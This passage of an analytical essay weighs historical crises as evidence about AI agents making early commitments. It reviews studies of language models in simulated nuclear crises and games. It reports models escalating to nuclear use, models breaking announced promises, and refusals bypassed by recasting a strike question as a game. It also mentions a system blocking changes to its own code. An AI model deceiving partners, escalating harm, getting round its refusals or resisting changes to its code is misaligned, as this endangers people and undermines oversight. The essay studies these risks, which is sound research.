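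George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out that in Korea, unlike in Vietnam, the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and an open invasion to repel, but he changed few minds. Khong drew on psychological research to explain why. People tend to choose an analogy that comes easily to mind and resembles the present on the surface, and they then interpret new facts to fit it.

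An experiment that Thomas Gilovich published in 1981 shows that even a slight resemblance to a past war can influence how people respond to a new crisis. Students read about an imaginary small country under threat and recommended a response. In one version, refugees were fleeing in boxcars, which recalled the Second World War. In another, they were fleeing in small boats, which recalled Vietnam. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention, although these details had no bearing on what the United States should do.

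A reader who has just followed the Kaiser's argument with Moltke may likewise give 1914 more weight than a ratio of 1.5 or 2 justifies. The details can make her more confident about what happened that evening, but they are not evidence about whether software would behave like a general staff. One safeguard is to list the features that made the historical commitments dangerous and check whether AI agents have them.

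### Delay, secrecy and delegated authority

The German general staff settled its plan long before July 1914, and the officers who wrote the orders for Soviet submarines did not foresee American practice depth charges. AI commitments could easily involve similar delays between decision and action, because a program can store an instruction for years and then carry it out in seconds. But developers can usually change a program more easily than a general staff could rewrite its railway timetables, so the delay is dangerous mainly if somebody has deliberately made the program hard to change.

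It is less clear whether AI commitments would be secret. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests large language models (LLMs) in games where each player submits a program that is open to inspection instead of choosing a move. The models wrote some cooperative programs and some deceptive ones, so openness alone does not ensure good behaviour.

Openness makes some useful commitments possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who promises to cooperate no matter what gives the other no reason to do the same. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that mutual cooperation can become stable if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other does too. But this requires the players to reveal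 their commitment strategies or even their source code, and companies and governments would often have good reasons to refuse.

Delegated authority is the feature of these cases that AI agents seem most likely to share, since people build agents to act for them. On B-59, officers who had received authority in advance could still decide not to use it, but a software commitment may leave nobody able to make that choice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. It predicts that companies will build them because they make agreements easier. Their main limitation for now is that a blockchain can handle only some kinds of transaction, so a smart contract can transfer digital money, for example, but cannot close a factory.

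AI agents therefore probably resemble the historical cases in delegation and could resemble them in delay, while secrecy depends on how people design and use the agents. These similarities make the cases somewhat relevant, but observing AI agents directly would be better.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers can run the same imaginary crisis many times, change one condition, and count the runs in which nothing happened, but historians can't do any of this with a real one.

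In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the more extreme action but was not told that it was an accident.

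At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred only three times, and two of those resulted from the random accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Testing a model only without time pressure could therefore mislead evaluators about how it will behave.

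The rules explain some of these results. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding usually meant losing territory, so the models may have refused to concede only because they were playing to win. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for them than escalation, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputation, but the incentive to win could have produced the same behavior, so the game cannot show which explanation is right.

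The games are also not independent of the historical cases. Payne loosely based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1958 to 1962, and the models' training text includes a lot of Cold War strategy. He replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same country profiles. This shows the profiles did not determine the results, but they may still have influenced them.

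Payne found support for Schelling's ideas about commitment, but the players in his simulation could not bind themselves to act on the intentions they announced. He also reports that when both sides believed each other's threats, conflict sometimes came faster. His main example is a game that Claude played against itself, which reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also found its own copy highly credible, and that game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Because the two games went in opposite directions, they are not much evidence about whether believing each other's threats speeds up conflict.

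A much larger study found less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed lists of policies in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and repeated each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. The model that chose to use them most often did so 1.9% of the time.

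Part of the gap between the two studies arises because one counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them in each game. If every choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring rules, the different models and the way players reacted to one another.

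Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers were unstable. All five repetitions agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between them. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was making the decision. A single game may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would usually act.

Presenting the choice as a game can also change how a model responds. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two fictional countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and the model makes the last of ten moves. Only its side has nuclear weapons, and using them wins outright. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when given the same decision as a move in an academic game. Results from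 games may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a real attack, although they also show that rewording a question can get around a refusal.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay considers abstract simulations like Payne's a poor guide to real escalation. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran more concrete scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose a regional war, and their use usually stayed limited. The more realistic scenarios are an advantage, but the commentary gives no figures. Because Keay gave the model historical cases, his results are also less independent of history.

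Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a far simpler game. In each round, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Chupilkin ran 320 games, 80 under each condition. Conflict broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 81.3% of those with three agents. It broke out in every game in which the agents knew there would be exactly ten rounds. An agent that knows which round is the last has nothing to lose by attacking then. Its opponent can foresee this and attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

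When two agents could exchange public messages, conflict fell to 42.5%. The messages were not binding, so the agents often kept the peace without being able to commit themselves. But the game was not structured like a commitment race. Attacking was the better choice in a single round whatever the other agent did, so the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a game of Chicken.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do what they say they will. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, the agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and acted after seeing what the others had announced. How often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about whether to visit a bar that is fun only when less than half full, but only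 10.2% in a game about overfishing. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort.

Breaking a promise sometimes helped the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left everyone better off. Mixing models from different companies caused problems because some agents treated announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoffs lasted through all ten rounds. This is a mild version of Kokotajlo's example, in which two systems follow sensible but incompatible rules.

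A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), found that models readily broke promises for their own gain in single-round games, although the researchers had assigned those promises to them. If an agent's promises are this unreliable, it will need something like a smart contract or a change to its own code to commit convincingly. None of these experiments on crises and promises gave agents such a device. A closer test would let two agents lock in demands before either could see the other's. Researchers could then vary how soon each demand became visible and whether the agents could undo it, and count how often the demands clashed.

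The experiments are better evidence about how current AI systems behave than about early commitment. Payne expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested, and they have. His results should make people less confident that AI systems will be cautious by default, but they do not justify a large increase in the reader's 39%.

### From danger to urgency

Even if danger is highly probable, the work is urgent only if AI systems will soon make important commitments that people will find hard to undo, and if work now will help more than work later.

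The historical cases do not show when AI systems will gain the authority to make such commitments. If that is a decade away, researchers might do better to wait until they can study systems more like the ones that will matter. The cases also do not show that AI commitments would be permanent. SIOP-62 was rigid, but its successor replaced it after 16 months. An AI commitment might last much longer if the system could block changes to its own code, but that is an engineering claim, and the historical cases are not evidence for it.

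There is some evidence that useful work is already possible. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to give language models surrogate goals. In its example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless Bob, a businessman, leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care just as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get his way. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

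The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and checked whether models responded to money-burning threats as they did to ordinary ones. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model decides whether a scenario contains a money-burning threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and responds to the new version without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

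These results show that the idea can work in a narrow setting. The agents could only give in or refuse, and the further training used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The method protects Bob only if his rival believes the agent has the surrogate goal.

The historical cases add little to the argument for urgency, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the important commitments will come soon, a 50% chance that people could not undo them, and a 10% chance that work now would prevent the harm. Multiplying these by the reader's 39% gives an overall chance of about 1% that the work prevents the harm. Without the cases, her 30% would have given 0.75%. Doubling the work's chance of success would raise the overall chance to about 2%, a much larger increase than all four cases produced.

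Weak evidence of danger can be enough to justify a cheap precaution, but the precaution may already be justified without it. Suppose a research programme costs 1 unit and, if the danger is real, prevents 1% of a loss of 1,000 units, which is 10 units. The programme is then worth funding whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. The historical cases raise the reader's probability from 30% to 39%, but she should support the programme at either probability, so they do not change her decision.

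This argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out what else the money and researchers could do. A programme that returns nearly four times its cost is still a poor choice if the same people could return ten times as much by working on another AI risk.

Avoiding early commitments is also a very different precaution from studying them. It may weaken deterrence or prevent useful agreements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI system that binds itself to erase any private information it receives, which makes it easier to trust. Suppose that a policy of avoiding commitments has the same cost and benefit as the research programme but also loses agreements worth 5 units if the danger is not real. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected gain is

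10*p* − 1 − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 6,

which is positive only when *p* is above 40%. The discounts for related cases, selection and relevance now decide the matter. At 57% the reader should favour the policy, and at 39% she should narrowly reject it.

### Opposite advice from the same history

The Cold War also provides arguments for committing early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from how the pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other. They expect something similar with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that saw a rival about to build it would try to disable the project. They call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

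A threat to attack a rival's AI project works only if the rival believes it and knows roughly what would trigger it, so governments have a reason to state their limits early. But a government committed to attacking any project that passes a certain point could attack a harmless one by mistake. People who warn against early commitment emphasise the false alarms of the Cold War, while supporters of deterrence point out that the superpowers never fought a nuclear war.

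Khong's warning about surface resemblance also applies here. Missiles and AI projects differ in how easily a rival can find and damage them, and in how easily their owner can replace them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over a race, but acknowledges that deterrence threatens military escalation and would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good. If AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, governments could carry out their deterrent threats only with missiles. The paper describes that situation as dangerously unstable.

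Agreements are another reason to commit early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

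Suppose two governments have even odds in a contest that gives the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the contest is worth only as much to it as a certain 100 units, because 100 is a hundred times the loser's share and a hundredth of the winner's. Both should therefore much prefer an even split of 5,000 each. But once one government thinks its chance of winning is above about 92%, it will refuse that split. If both wait until they understand the situation better, the deal may no longer be available.

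Forethought recognises that such a deal would be hard to enforce, because the side that pulled ahead would have a strong reason to break it. One proposal is for each side to hand decisions to AI systems that would retaliate against any violation, even when retaliating no longer served that side's interests. Forethought compares this with the Soviet "Dead Hand", but expects an AI version to be much less crude because it could match its response to the size of the violation. That would make small mistakes less dangerous, but the other side might still be unable to verify what the system would do.

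The essay also warns about the risk of deciding too soon. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. To avoid similar mistakes, Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, and letting parties cancel a deal if a later AI system judges that they made it unwisely.

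Another safeguard is a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the governments that signed it did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks the review provision may have made the treaty possible. But a time limit on an agreement about AI could encourage each side to spend those years racing for a stronger position in the next negotiation, and the agreement might then collapse.
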